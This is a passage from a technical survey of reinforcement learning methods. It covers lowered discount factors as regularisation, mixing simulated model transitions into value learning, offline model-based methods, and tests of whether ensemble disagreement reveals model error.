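| Discount factor 0.9, ε = 0.5 | 7.75 and 5.05 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Discount factor 0.45, no mixing | 5.5 and 2.8 | 4.15 | 1.45 | 2.7 |

Mixing and halving the discount factor both halve A's lead. The values in the last two rows differ by 2.25 for both pairs. This offset changes from round to round but is the same for every pair, so the two methods choose the same actions. In simulations by Rathnam and colleagues, the two methods' losses were identical at every ε and ranged from about 0.9 to 1.8.

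### Why the update is not pessimistic

Mixing changes each target by γε[C − V(s′)], so it lowers the target if the next state is worth more than C and raises it if the next state is worth less. In the example, mixing lowers A from 7.3 to 6.4 but raises B from 1.9 to 3.7, even though B has less data.

Pessimistic value iteration instead subtracts an amount that is very likely to be at least as large as the estimation error, and its performance guarantee depends on this. Rathnam and colleagues note that the guarantee therefore doesn't cover their method.

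If C were the lowest state value instead of the average, mixing could never raise a target. Hu and colleagues rely on this case when they describe a lower discount factor as pessimism. If ε is the same for every pair, the choice of C doesn't affect the policy.

With separate weights, the choice of C affects B's value. If B gets a weight of 0.8 because it has so little data, it is worth 4.8 when C is the average, but still only 1.9 when C is the minimum.

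### A penalty on large values

Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves a value estimate a small fraction of the way toward its target after each transition. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) proved in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that lowering the discount factor in TD learning is equivalent to penalising large values.

The proof rewrites a single update. With a planning discount factor of γp, the gap is r + γpV(s′) − V(s). Taking out a factor of γp/γ leaves

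(γ/γp)r + γV(s′) − V(s) − [(γ − γp)/γp]V(s).

Without its last term, this is an ordinary update at the true discount factor with larger rewards. The last term pulls V(s) toward zero in proportion to its size, just as a penalty of λV(s)² would, where λ = (γ − γp)/(2γp). The factor taken out of the update only makes the steps smaller. With γ = 0.99 and γp = 0.66, the rewards are 1.5 times as large and λ is 0.25. The result holds for neural networks as well as tables, because both versions of the algorithm produce the same parameters at every step.

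The penalty applies once per observed transition, so a state seen 20 times receives ten times as much of it as a state seen twice, and an unseen state receives none. The ratio (γ − γp)/γp also appears in the formula for the implied prior magnitude, which has the same drawback. The more common L2 penalty sums the squares of all parameters with equal weight, so in a table of values it most influences the states with the least data.

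Amit and colleagues compared the two penalties in random four-by-four grids with a true discount factor of 0.99, averaging over 1,000 environments. In most tests, the learner estimated the value of a policy that moves at random. With few trajectories, a lower discount factor greatly reduced the error, and an L2 penalty helped about as much. Both helped more in environments where the agent's starting position influenced its later positions for longer, which made a short trajectory less representative of the whole grid.

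Amit and colleagues expected a lower discount factor to help less when the data were uneven, because it regularises rarely visited states less, and it did in their tests with 400 transitions. But the L2 penalty also helped less with uneven data, although it penalises all states equally, so weak regularisation of rare states can't be the whole explanation.

Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots with TD3, an actor-critic method in which one network (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) chooses actions. They limited training to at most 200,000 time steps and measured performance by total undiscounted reward, averaged over 20 training runs. Lowering the discount factor sometimes improved performance substantially. The best discount factors were around 0.99 with 200,000 steps and generally lower with shorter training, such as 0.8 for a four-legged robot. The L2 penalty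 did better on some tasks and worse on others. They recommend searching for the best discount factor separately for each environment and amount of data.

### Separate weights do worse without a model

In model-based planning, separate weights for each state-action pair had matched or come close to the best single weight. Rathnam and colleagues tried the same idea in fitted Q-iteration. In each round, they gave every pair the weight ε that minimised the squared error of its Q value. One version counted each pair's error in proportion to its share of the data, and the other counted all pairs equally. The two versions did worse than both the model-based method and a single fixed weight.

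The formula for ε requires the true Q values, but the algorithm must use its current estimates. To test whether this was the problem, Rathnam and colleagues computed the weights from the true values. These weights did better than no regularisation in the random chain and GridWorld, but losses in all three small environments, including River Swim, were still higher than with model-based methods. The improvement in the random chain disappeared when the weights came from estimated values.

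Their explanation is that the method minimises the wrong error. Transition probabilities add up to 1, so a model can't overestimate all of them at once, but a learner can overestimate every Q value. Suppose it overestimates the Q values of three actions by 5 each, and the constant C is the average estimate, 10. If we ignore rewards and discounting, the best weights are as follows.

| Action | True value | Estimate | ε with the smallest error | Mixed estimate |
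|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| Y | 6 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Z | 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

X and Y are above the average, so moving them all the way down to it reduces their errors. Z is below the average, so any mixing would increase its error. The total squared error falls from 75 to 50, but X and Y are now tied. The original estimates were less accurate but ranked the actions correctly, and the policy depends only on the ranking.

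The version that counts all pairs equally also has a mistake in its published formula for the variance of a Q value, which subtracts each covariance twice. For a pair that leads to states worth 10 and 8 with equal probability, the variance of one sampled next-state value is 1, but the formula gives −39. If the code contains the same mistake, its weights don't minimise the error.

The method that beat every fixed strength in continuous River Swim also averages values, but it calculates its weights from errors in the predicted next state, so averaging does not seem to be the problem. Rathnam and colleagues also propose a version of Q-learning with weights based on transitions. With probability ε, the agent updates Q using a simulated next state drawn from the prior, without acting. Otherwise, it acts and learns from the real next state. They present this only as a proof of concept, and it loses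 Q-learning's memory advantage because the agent has to store transition counts to calculate ε.

Rathnam and colleagues repeated the River Swim comparison with 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17 trajectories of 20 steps each, using ideal weights for the pair-specific methods. With two trajectories, losses ranged from about 15 to 35 across all methods and strengths. With more trajectories, the performance gap between the model-free and model-based methods narrowed, but once the model-free methods had enough data to do well, regularisation was no longer needed.

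### Lower discount factors in offline learning

Offline agents usually have other protection against unfamiliar actions, so it isn't obvious that they also need a lower discount factor. Hu and colleagues proved a bound for pessimistic value iteration with a lowered discount factor γp, which contains the same short-sightedness term as the 2015 bound by Jiang and colleagues. The rest of the bound is proportional to √(c/N) / (1 − γp)², apart from a logarithm, where N is the number of transitions and c measures how poorly the data cover the situations that the best policy would reach. Making c four times as large raises this term about as much as losing three quarters of the data, and both changes favour a lower γp.

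In 2022 they tested this on simulated walking and running robots from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Each training set had 50 trajectories from a moderately good policy, plus up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. In the table below, TD3+BC is a version of TD3 that also imitates the recorded actions, BCQ considers only actions similar to the recorded ones, and COMBO trains partly on transitions from a learned model. Scores run from roughly 0 to 100. The lower discount factor was 0.9 for BCQ on Hopper and 0.95 for the others.

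| Robot and method | No random fragments, γp = 0.99 | No random fragments, lower γp | 100 random fragments, γp = 0.99 | 100 random fragments, lower γp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, TD3+BC | 62 | 52 | 2 | 47 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 53 | 40 | 1 | 42 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3+BC | 45 | 47 | 47 | 46 |
| Walker2d, COMBO | 26 | 66 | 13 | 71 |

For TD3+BC on Walker2d and BCQ on Hopper, the lower discount factor lowered scores by 10 to 13 points on clean data but prevented a collapse on noisy data. It made little difference on HalfCheetah. It improved COMBO's scores even without random fragments, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the transitions COMBO generates from its model. Each result averages only three training runs, but the largest differences are far greater than the variation between runs.

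With TD3+BC, the best discount factor was higher when there were more trajectories or a stronger pull toward the recorded actions. A designer who already uses strong regularisation therefore has less reason to lower the discount factor. Hu and colleagues found that values between 0.95 and 0.99 usually worked, but they don't give a rule for choosing one from the dataset.

Another experiment tested whether a lower discount factor provides enough pessimism on its own, using an ensemble version of soft actor-critic (SAC). On a pen-turning task for a robotic hand, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the score from 4 to 97. On a ball-moving task, the score stayed below 1 at both values. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the discount factor, because the algorithm also used an ensemble of up to 50 value networks, and the paper lists ensembles among existing conservative methods.

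As future work, Hu and colleagues suggested finer control than a single discount factor allows.

### Learning a discount factor for each state

In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to choose a discount factor for each state, usually between 0.9 and 0.999. If the network is trained to minimise the squared gap between the value estimate and its target, r + γ(s)V(s′), it can reduce the gap by choosing a γ(s) that makes the target depend less on the future. In a navigation test, training it this way produced nearly the same discount factor, about 0.91, in every state.

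AdaGamma instead compares r + γ(s)V(s′) with the discounted sum of the next five rewards and the value of the state reached after them, using a separate reference discount factor. If r is 1, V(s′) is 10 and this sum is 10.5, the best γ(s) is 0.95. With this training, the discount factors varied about 15 times as much between states. The average reward on that navigation task was only slightly higher, at 27.2 compared with 26.4 for the nearly constant version.

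Wang and colleagues tested the method with SAC on two simulated robots, using five training runs per setting. They also tested a rule that lowers the discount factor where two value networks disagree, a simple form of ensemble disagreement.

| Discount factor | Reward on Humanoid | Reward on Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.99 | 5,371 | 3,101 |
| Best fixed value tried (0.98 for Humanoid, 0.975 for Ant) | 6,346 | 3,779 |
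| Lowered where two value networks disagree | 6,606 | 3,621 |
| AdaGamma | 6,908 | 4,130 |

On Humanoid, lowering the fixed discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98 would have achieved nearly two thirds of AdaGamma's improvement. The remaining 9% gain is much larger than the variation between runs. On Ant, AdaGamma's lead over the best fixed value is also 9%, but its results had a standard deviation of 1,155, so five runs are too few to establish the difference. With PPO, another standard algorithm, the gains over the best fixed values were small.

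AdaGamma does not correct the weakness that Rathnam and colleagues identified. Its discount factor depends on how well the one-step target matches the five-step calculation, not on how often an action has been tried. All actions in a state also share the same discount factor, so AdaGamma can't use a different one for the action with the least data.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method on JD Logistics' commercial platform, where an agent chose which coupons to offer. They randomly divided about a million users between SAC with AdaGamma and standard SAC. Over four weeks, AdaGamma produced a consistently larger increase in orders per user, while the overall rate of coupon discounts was nearly the same in both groups. With only two groups, the experiment can't show how much of the gain a better fixed discount factor would have produced.

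## Experiments that mix simulated transitions into neural-network learners

The version of Q-learning that Rathnam and colleagues proposed, which sometimes updates on a simulated next state, is a variant of an older scheme called Dyna. Richard Sutton introduced Dyna in 1990. A Dyna agent repeats four steps:

1. Act in the real environment and store the transition.
2. Update the transition model with the stored data.
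3. Pick states from the store, choose an action in each, and have the model generate a reward and a next state.
4. Update the value estimates on real and simulated transitions together.

The value learner learns from real and simulated transitions in the same way, so the agent can learn more from each real step. In most neural-network versions, the model is a network trained on the agent's own data. Unlike a designer's prior, the simulated transitions then add no outside knowledge, and they help only where the model generalises better than the value network.

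### How far to simulate

A rollout is a chain of simulated transitions, each starting where the previous one ended. In 2019, Janner and colleagues published MBPO, an algorithm that made short rollouts standard. MBPO simulates only a few steps, rather than whole episodes, from states the agent actually visited, including ones late in an episode, so errors have little time to build up. It also trains a small ensemble of networks and picks one at random for each simulated step, so a policy gains less by exploiting any one network's errors.

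*HaM-World* includes a test of longer chains. Its agent simulates many candidate action sequences in a learned model, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again. It normally plans 6 steps ahead. The experiment changed this number without retraining the networks, on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated robots.

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best return (and its horizon) | Return at 20 steps |
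|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 |
| Cheetah Run | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 |
| Finger Spin | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 |
| Reacher Easy | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 |

Planning 20 steps ahead gave a lower return than planning 6 steps ahead on three of the four tasks, and it took three to five times as long. The model's prediction error was 8 to 16 times as large after 20 steps as after 3. Model error may not fully explain the lower returns, because return fell by only 16% on Reacher Easy, which had the largest 20-step error, but by 86% on Finger Spin. The planner also tried the same number of candidate sequences at every horizon, so it searched the longer sequences less thoroughly.

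This experiment used the model to choose actions, whereas Dyna trains a value learner on the model's output. Two other studies found that Dyna-style training itself can do harm. *Hallucinating Value* (Jafferjee et al., 2020) examines states that a model generates but that can't occur in the real environment. The value network has no real data about these states, so its estimates for them can be badly wrong, and updates then pass the errors back to real states. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) found that Dyna-style algorithms did well on the tasks in OpenAI Gym, another standard collection. But adding simulated rollouts made performance significantly worse on most DeepMind Control Suite tasks, even though the two collections have similar robots and the same physics engine.

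### MAD-TD: simulated data as a regulariser

Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) obtained good results on the hardest tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite with a very small amount of simulated data in *MAD-TD*. They aimed to fix a problem with agents that update their networks many times per real step. Such agents should learn more from the same experience, but their value estimates often become far too high and training becomes unstable.

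Voelcker and colleagues trace much of this to actions the agent has never tried. To update on a real transition, the learner needs the value of the action its current policy would take in the next state. The store contains that state but often not that action.

Suppose the agent has always turned left in a certain state, and turning left is worth 5. The value network has no data on turning right there but estimates its value at 20, so the policy switches to turning right. Updates to earlier states now use this estimate, and no stored transition corrects it. If the model predicts that turning right gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 4, then with a discount factor of 0.99, a simulated transition supplies a target of 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96, and training on it lowers the estimate.

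To measure the problem, Voelcker and colleagues trained a TD3 agent to make a simulated dog walk and held back 5% of its transitions from training. The value network's error was larger on the held-back transitions than on the training data, as in ordinary overfitting. When they reset the simulator to the held-back states and took the current policy's preferred action, the error was larger still. Overestimation also grew as they raised the number of updates per real step from 1 to 8 and 16. The agent already had common protections, including using the lower estimate from two value networks.

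They also show why unfamiliar actions can destabilise learning when the value function is a weighted sum of fixed features. The matrix that governs the updates has one part that always favours stability and another that can make the values diverge. The second part depends on the difference between the current policy and the policies that collected the data, and it disappears if the policies are the same. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose features change during training.

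MAD-TD replaces 5% of each training batch with simulated transitions. Each one is a single step from a stored state, using the current policy's action and the model's predicted reward and next state.

This 5% differs from the mixing weight ε for a state-action pair because the real and simulated transitions start from the same states but often involve different actions. Most of the evidence about an action the agent has tried many times is real, while all the evidence about an untried action comes from the model. The model therefore acts as a prior for pairs with no observations, whereas lowering the discount factor provides no estimate for them. The 5% determines how strongly this prior influences a network that must also fit the real data.

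Voelcker and colleagues ran their main tests on a simulated humanoid and dog, with ten training runs per task. As the number of updates per step rose, performance on the dog tasks stagnated or fell without simulated data, but improved or stayed level with 5% simulated data. Extra updates brought only small gains except when the dog had to run, so the main benefit was stability.

MAD-TD matched or outperformed two strong algorithms overall. One of these, BRO, periodically resets its networks and retrains them, and it performed poorly without the resets. MAD-TD hardly improved with resets, so it can be trained without them. This is useful outside simulation, where an agent with freshly reset networks may act dangerously.

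Several variations help to explain the result:

- When the simulated transitions used random actions instead of the policy's, performance fell to about the level without simulated data. The benefit therefore comes from correcting the values of actions the policy prefers, and not simply from having more data. SynthER, a method that adds generated data without targeting these actions, failed on most of the same tasks.
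- Smaller models gave worse results. A model with 64 units per layer still helped a little, but still smaller ones did worse than no simulated data.
- Raising the simulated share well above 5% brought no statistically significant gain, and very high shares made performance worse. Voelcker and colleagues attribute this to the agent learning to exploit the model's errors.

The agent trained without simulated data also trained a model and used its internal representation of the state, so comparing it with MAD-TD isolates the effect of the simulated transitions. But these transitions start only from states that earlier policies reached, so they can't correct values elsewhere. MAD-TD also did worse than BRO on some simple tasks, possibly because its networks were larger than those tasks needed.

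### Choosing weights for simulated transitions

MAD-TD gives every simulated transition the same weight, although a model is usually more accurate in some states than in others. Huang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Reweight Imaginary Transitions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate network to choose a weight between 0 and 1 for each transition. The value network first takes a trial step on weighted simulated data:

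θ′ = θ − μ Σ wᵢ ∇J(simulated transition i; θ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters, J for its training error, μ for the step size and wᵢ for the weights. The method then measures the error on real transitions after this step, J(real; θ′), and adjusts the weight network to reduce it. It does the same for the policy network. A simulated transition gains weight if it pushes the parameters in a direction that also reduces the error on real data.

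These weights reflect how useful a transition currently is, which can differ from how accurate it is. Suppose the current estimate is 5 and the real data give a target of 8. A simulated transition with a target of 12 is off by 4, but it moves the estimate toward 8, so it gains weight. Once the estimate reaches 8, the same transition would push it too high, so its weight falls.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robots, with 200,000 real steps each. The baseline without simulated data is SAC, which they also used to train the other two versions.

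| Robot | No simulated data | Simulated data, no reweighting | Simulated data, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 922 | 4,034 | 4,614 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,129 | 11,854 | 9,780 |
| Hopper | 2,365 | 2,203 | 2,824 |
| SlimHumanoid | 1,892 | 1,437 | 11,756 |
| Swimmer | 50 | 27 | 82 |
| Walker2d | 1,643 | 2,674 | 4,962 |

Without reweighting, simulated data lowered the average return on three of the six robots, though each of these differences was within the variation between runs. With learned weights, simulated data raised the average return on all six. On HalfCheetah, however, the weights reduced the return by 17% compared with no reweighting. The large gain on SlimHumanoid is uncertain because its standard deviation was nearly as large as its mean.

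The check against real data can also miss the mistake MAD-TD tries to correct, which is valuing an action too highly because the agent has never tried it. The target for a real transition includes the network's own value for the policy's next action, so the target can contain the same mistake.

**Penalties and cut-offs.** Two offline methods from 2020 use an ensemble to decide how far to trust the model. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward:

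r̃ = r̂ − λU(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, U measures the ensemble's uncertainty, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, sets a limit c instead. While U(s, a) stays at or below c, the simulation continues normally. If U exceeds c, the episode ends with a large negative reward.

Both are forms of pessimism, and they affect learning differently than a low weight does. The learner ignores a doubtful transition with a weight of zero and keeps whatever value the network already gives that action. A penalty teaches the learner that the action is bad, which protects against a network that overestimates the value of untried actions.

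**Horizons that depend on the state.** In 2019, Xiao and colleagues proposed simulating further from states where the model is more accurate:

H(s) = the largest h for which E_h(s) ≤ c.

Here E_h(s) is the model error the agent expects to accumulate over h steps from state s. It equals the error of the first step plus the error over the remaining h − 1, so the agent can learn E with temporal-difference methods, much as it learns values.

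Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, stop a rollout when its recent history no longer resembles the recorded data. A network turns each short sequence of transitions into a vector z. The rollout continues while

(1/K) Σ ‖z − zⱼ‖ ≤ c,

where the sum is over the K nearest vectors from the recorded data. Their reason for using whole sequences is that each step can look plausible while the sequence as a whole drifts away from anything real. They also found ensemble disagreement a poor guide to this drift.

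In one experiment, agents trained on 100 of the 1,000 episodes in each of three datasets. On HalfCheetah, they scored about 67 without simulated data and 88 with it, close to the 93 reached with the full dataset. Fixed horizons and a cut-off based on ensemble disagreement helped less consistently across the three robots. The accepted rollouts were short, with average lengths between 3.7 and 6.2 steps.

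**Weighting several horizons.** Instead of choosing one horizon, an agent can average predictions from several. Buckman and colleagues used this idea in 2018, weighting each prediction by the inverse of its variance. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) uses a modified formula:

weight of horizon h = exp(1/σ_h²) / Σ exp(1/σ_k²),

where σ_h² is the variance of the h-step return across an ensemble and the sum is over all horizons k. If the variances are 0.5, 1 and 2 for horizons of one, two and three steps, the weights are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14.

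The exponential makes these weights depend on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the variances by 100 and make the three weights almost equal, while dividing every reward by ten would put nearly all the weight on the one-step prediction. Ordinary inverse-variance weights, which are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 in this example, don't change with the units.

Both formulas also miss errors that all ensemble members share. In the 2026 method, the members predict different next states but use the same value function at the end of the rollout. If that function is wrong, their one-step predictions can agree closely and still be wrong. Short rollouts depend most on the value function, so the weighting can favour them when they are least accurate.

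### Offline learning with and without pessimism

MOPO and similar offline methods combine short rollouts with pessimism. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, argue that this combination sacrifices too much performance when the recorded behaviour is poor. Their method, NEUBAY, trains a policy to do well on average across an ensemble of models, with no penalty for uncertainty. The policy has a memory, so it can adapt to the real environment while acting in it.

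A choice between two actions illustrates the argument. The dataset covers only one of them, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The ensemble's predictions for the other action are about ten times as uncertain. With a large enough penalty, the agent always takes the familiar action. Without the penalty, it tries the unfamiliar action for a while and then keeps whichever gives more reward.

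Suppose the agent will make 100 choices and uses ten of them to test the unfamiliar action. If that action yields a reward only 20% of the time, the agent loses 3 units of reward on average by testing it. If it yields a reward 80% of the time, switching to it permanently gains up to 30 units. The argument for testing is weaker in medicine, where the agent may not be free to experiment and a single bad trial can do serious harm.

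#### Long rollouts instead of a penalty

Without a penalty, something else has to limit overestimation. Ni and colleagues use long rollouts. After H simulated steps, the target for the first action is in effect

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_H + γ^H Q,

where Q is the value network's estimate for the state and action at the end of the rollout. Discounting reduces the effect of an error in Q. If Q is 100 too high and γ is 0.99, the error adds 95 to the target after 5 steps, 53 after 64 and 8 after 256. In exchange, the target depends more on the model's predicted states and rewards.

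Three design choices keep the model usable for that long. The first is a large ensemble of 100 networks. The second is layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so the total movement can grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. The predictions can still be wrong, but in one test without layer normalisation the predicted states diverged after about ten steps. The third is a cut-off that ends a rollout when ensemble disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the real data. NEUBAY therefore still uses disagreement to limit rollout length, but not to lower rewards.

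With this cut-off, rollouts often lasted hundreds of steps. On 21 of the 23 datasets with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. Kim and Sreenath had far less data and used an ensemble of seven, and their rollouts on similar robots averaged 4 to 6 steps.

Ni and colleagues then shortened the rollouts or added a penalty. They shortened the rollouts in the next table by lowering the cut-off to the 99th percentile of disagreement in the real data. The penalties are in multiples of the average disagreement. NeoRL, like D4RL, is a collection of offline datasets. The Adroit tasks use a robotic hand, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze. The averages for Adroit and AntMaze omit tasks on which scores were zero.

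| Tasks | Long rollouts, no penalty | Shorter rollouts, no penalty | Long rollouts, penalty 0.2 | Long rollouts, penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 45.1 | 80.4 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 36.3 | 59.8 | 42.5 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 16.0 | 34.2 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 38.4 | 3.2 | 12.0 |

Shorter rollouts without a penalty did badly on the walking and running tasks, where the value estimates became far too high. A moderate penalty made almost no difference on D4RL but lowered the average elsewhere. The comparison is biased towards the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings for that version and then left them unchanged.

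They did this tuning separately for each dataset, by testing policies in the true environment. Many offline studies do the same, but a designer who has only recorded data can't. Among other settings, they tuned the share of real transitions. Earlier pessimistic methods commonly used only 5% real data, the reverse of MAD-TD's proportions, and this often worked poorly in NEUBAY. Ni and colleagues regard a larger real share as a mild regulariser, since it limits how much the learner relies on the model.

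#### Which datasets benefit

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of these leads were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, 5 of the 7 with medium-quality behaviour and a moderate variety of actions, and only 3 of the 15 with medium-quality behaviour and little variety of actions.

The good results on low-quality data fit the two-action example. But adapting to the real environment explains little of the performance on the walking and running tasks. When Ni and colleagues removed the memory that the policy uses to adapt, the average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. Memory mattered far more in AntMaze, where the average score without it was 1.3.

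#### Reweighting the models themselves

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, also avoid an uncertainty penalty, but they give each model in the ensemble its own weight. Starting from equal weights, the weight of model T is proportional to

exp(−β F(T)),

where F(T) is an average squared gap. One side of the gap is the value network's current estimate for an action. The other is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state that model T predicts. With β = 1, two models with average squared gaps of 1 and 3 would get weights of 88% and 12%.

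Lin and colleagues call these weights a posterior, but F compares each model with the value network rather than with recorded next states. All the models have already learned from the recorded data, but a model can gain further weight by matching a wrong value estimate.

The weights can also concentrate on very few models. The ensemble of ten was equivalent to 1.3 to 2 equally weighted models on the HalfCheetah datasets, and 3.3 to 7.5 on Hopper.

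Scores fell by 2% to 68%, depending on the dataset, when the method used equal weights instead. Lin and colleagues describe their method as free of pessimism, and it doesn't penalise uncertainty, but it is still cautious in that it penalises the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. Removing this penalty lowered scores by 5% to 79%.

It averaged 91.2 on 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, the strongest alternative tested. The reported p-value for this difference, 0.029, corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06.

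The average of 91.2 and NEUBAY's average of 80.1 cover different sets of datasets, so the next table compares the methods on the 12 datasets that appear in both studies. It includes VIPO, the best pessimistic method on these datasets in the comparison by Ni and colleagues. A separate column shows the results for one of the 12, which records a moderately good policy on the one-legged Hopper robot.

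| Method | Main protection against model errors | Average of 12 | Hopper, medium | Average of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOReL | Ends uncertain rollouts with a large negative reward | 64.3 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| MOPO | Uncertainty penalty | 70.3 | 62.8 | 71.0 |
| VIPO | Pessimism | 83.6 | 107.7 | 81.4 |
| NEUBAY (Ni and colleagues) | Long rollouts with a disagreement cut-off | 80.1 | 54.2 | 82.5 |
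| Lin and colleagues | Model weights and a pull toward recorded behaviour | 84.0 | 108.5 | 81.7 |

The newer methods clearly improve on those from 2020, but pessimism doesn't distinguish the best results from the rest. NEUBAY's lower overall average comes entirely from one Hopper dataset, where its score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 when Ni and colleagues added an uncertainty penalty. On the other 11 datasets, the last three methods are within about one point of each other, which is a small difference given that some of NEUBAY's results varied by around 20 points between training runs.

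## Tests of whether ensemble disagreement reveals model error

Many of the penalties, cut-offs and weights in recent methods depend on ensemble disagreement. These measures protect an agent only if the ensemble members disagree where the model is wrong.

### Why members can be wrong together

Ensemble members should agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) notes that the uncertainty behind this disagreement would vanish with unlimited data, while randomness in the environment would remain.

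Disagreement can't reveal an error that all ensemble members share. The members usually have the same network design and data source, and sometimes they share most of their parameters.

Suppose two models in an ensemble have learned from data on a dry floor how far a robot's push moves a block. A standard push moves the block 10 cm on the dry floor and 25 cm on a wet one. The models' inputs don't show whether the floor is wet, so both models predict about 10 cm in either case. Their predictions differ for a much harder push because that action is unfamiliar.

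| Situation | Predictions (cm) | True distance | Spread | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard push, dry floor | 9.8 and 10.2 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Standard push, wet floor | 9.8 and 10.2 | 25 | 0.2 | 15 |
| Harder push, dry floor | 14 and 22 | 19 | 4 | 1 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the two predictions. The members' average squared error always equals the squared spread plus the squared error of their average prediction. The sum is 16 + 1 for the harder push and 0.04 + 225 for the wet floor, and disagreement measures only the first term. A penalty proportional to disagreement would be 20 times as large for the harder push, even though the average prediction is far more accurate in that case. Adding members trained on the same data would leave the 15 cm error unchanged.

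### A test with a slippery floor

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement reveals model error in Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. The world model, DINO-WM, encodes each camera image with a network whose parameters stay fixed. A predictor then takes up to three recent encodings and an action, and outputs the encoding of the next image. Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors on a resampled set of 4,000 episodes. They also trained a small network to read the block's position from the encodings, so they could measure errors in pixels.

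They used Spearman's rank correlation to test whether disagreement was highest for the worst predictions. This correlation is 1 if two orderings match and near 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.56 for one-step predictions in familiar conditions. Moving blocks are harder to predict, but that explained only part of the correlation, which was still 0.41 after they controlled for how far the block moved. When the predictors ran on their own output, as they do during planning, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15.

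Khan and Šiljak then changed the environment partway through 200 simulated episodes and compared each with an otherwise identical episode without the change. The predictors kept receiving real images and predicted one step ahead.

| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
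| New lighting, same physics | No real change | × 1.13 |

An alarm that goes off in 5% of unchanged episodes went off in only 2% of those with a slippery floor.

Disagreement did not reliably reveal the larger error on unfamiliar actions, even though these should be easier to detect because the predictors receive the action as an input. After the predictors had run on their own output for ten steps, their error was 2.6 times as large with unfamiliar actions as with familiar ones (99 pixels against 38), but their disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. By step 50, they disagreed less with unfamiliar actions than with familiar ones.

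The ensemble did detect hard cases within familiar conditions and changes in the images' appearance. Replacing the earlier images with ones from a different episode raised disagreement by 24% to 28%.

To explain the slippery-floor result, Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier images with copies of the current one, which removes all evidence of the block's motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the one-step prediction error by less than 3%, both for their three predictors and for the published DINO-WM model. A separate classifier could often recognise the slippery floor from the encoded images, so they contained some evidence of the change. But friction was the same throughout the training data, and the block moved only while the pusher touched it. The current image and action were therefore nearly enough to predict the next image, and using past motion could do little to reduce the predictors'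 error in training. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help unless its members also used this evidence.

Khan and Šiljak trained their predictors for only about 5% of the published model's training steps, so better-trained ones might raise alarms at different rates. The study also covers only one task and one type of world model. They don't claim that MOPO and MOReL, which work with low-dimensional states instead of images, fail in the same way.

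A more direct check is to compare each prediction with the image that follows. This observed error doubled on the slippery floor, and it triggered an alarm in 85% of episodes in which the simulator suddenly shoved the block by 80 pixels. Like the prior-data gap, it tests a model against real outcomes, but the agent can measure it only after acting. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses observed errors to set a safety margin for later decisions. In simulation and on real hardware, this led to significantly fewer failures than existing safety filters for such models.

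### Ranking errors and measuring their size

Disagreement can rank predictions correctly by error and still greatly underestimate the size of the error. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined a published five-member ensemble that models a four-legged robot. The ensemble's designers subtract the disagreement among its members from the reward. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. This figure isn't comparable with Khan and Šiljak's 0.56 because it pools predictions from different steps, which can inflate the correlation if disagreement and error both grow over time. Disagreement still ranked errors better than the step number alone did.

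The ensemble's disagreement was far too small. If the spread were the correct standard deviation of normally distributed errors, 68% of errors would be smaller than it. Only 16% of errors were smaller at one step, and 4.6% over 100 steps. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368 steps. A stronger penalty can correct for a constant factor, but no single penalty strength fits a factor that grows with rollout length.

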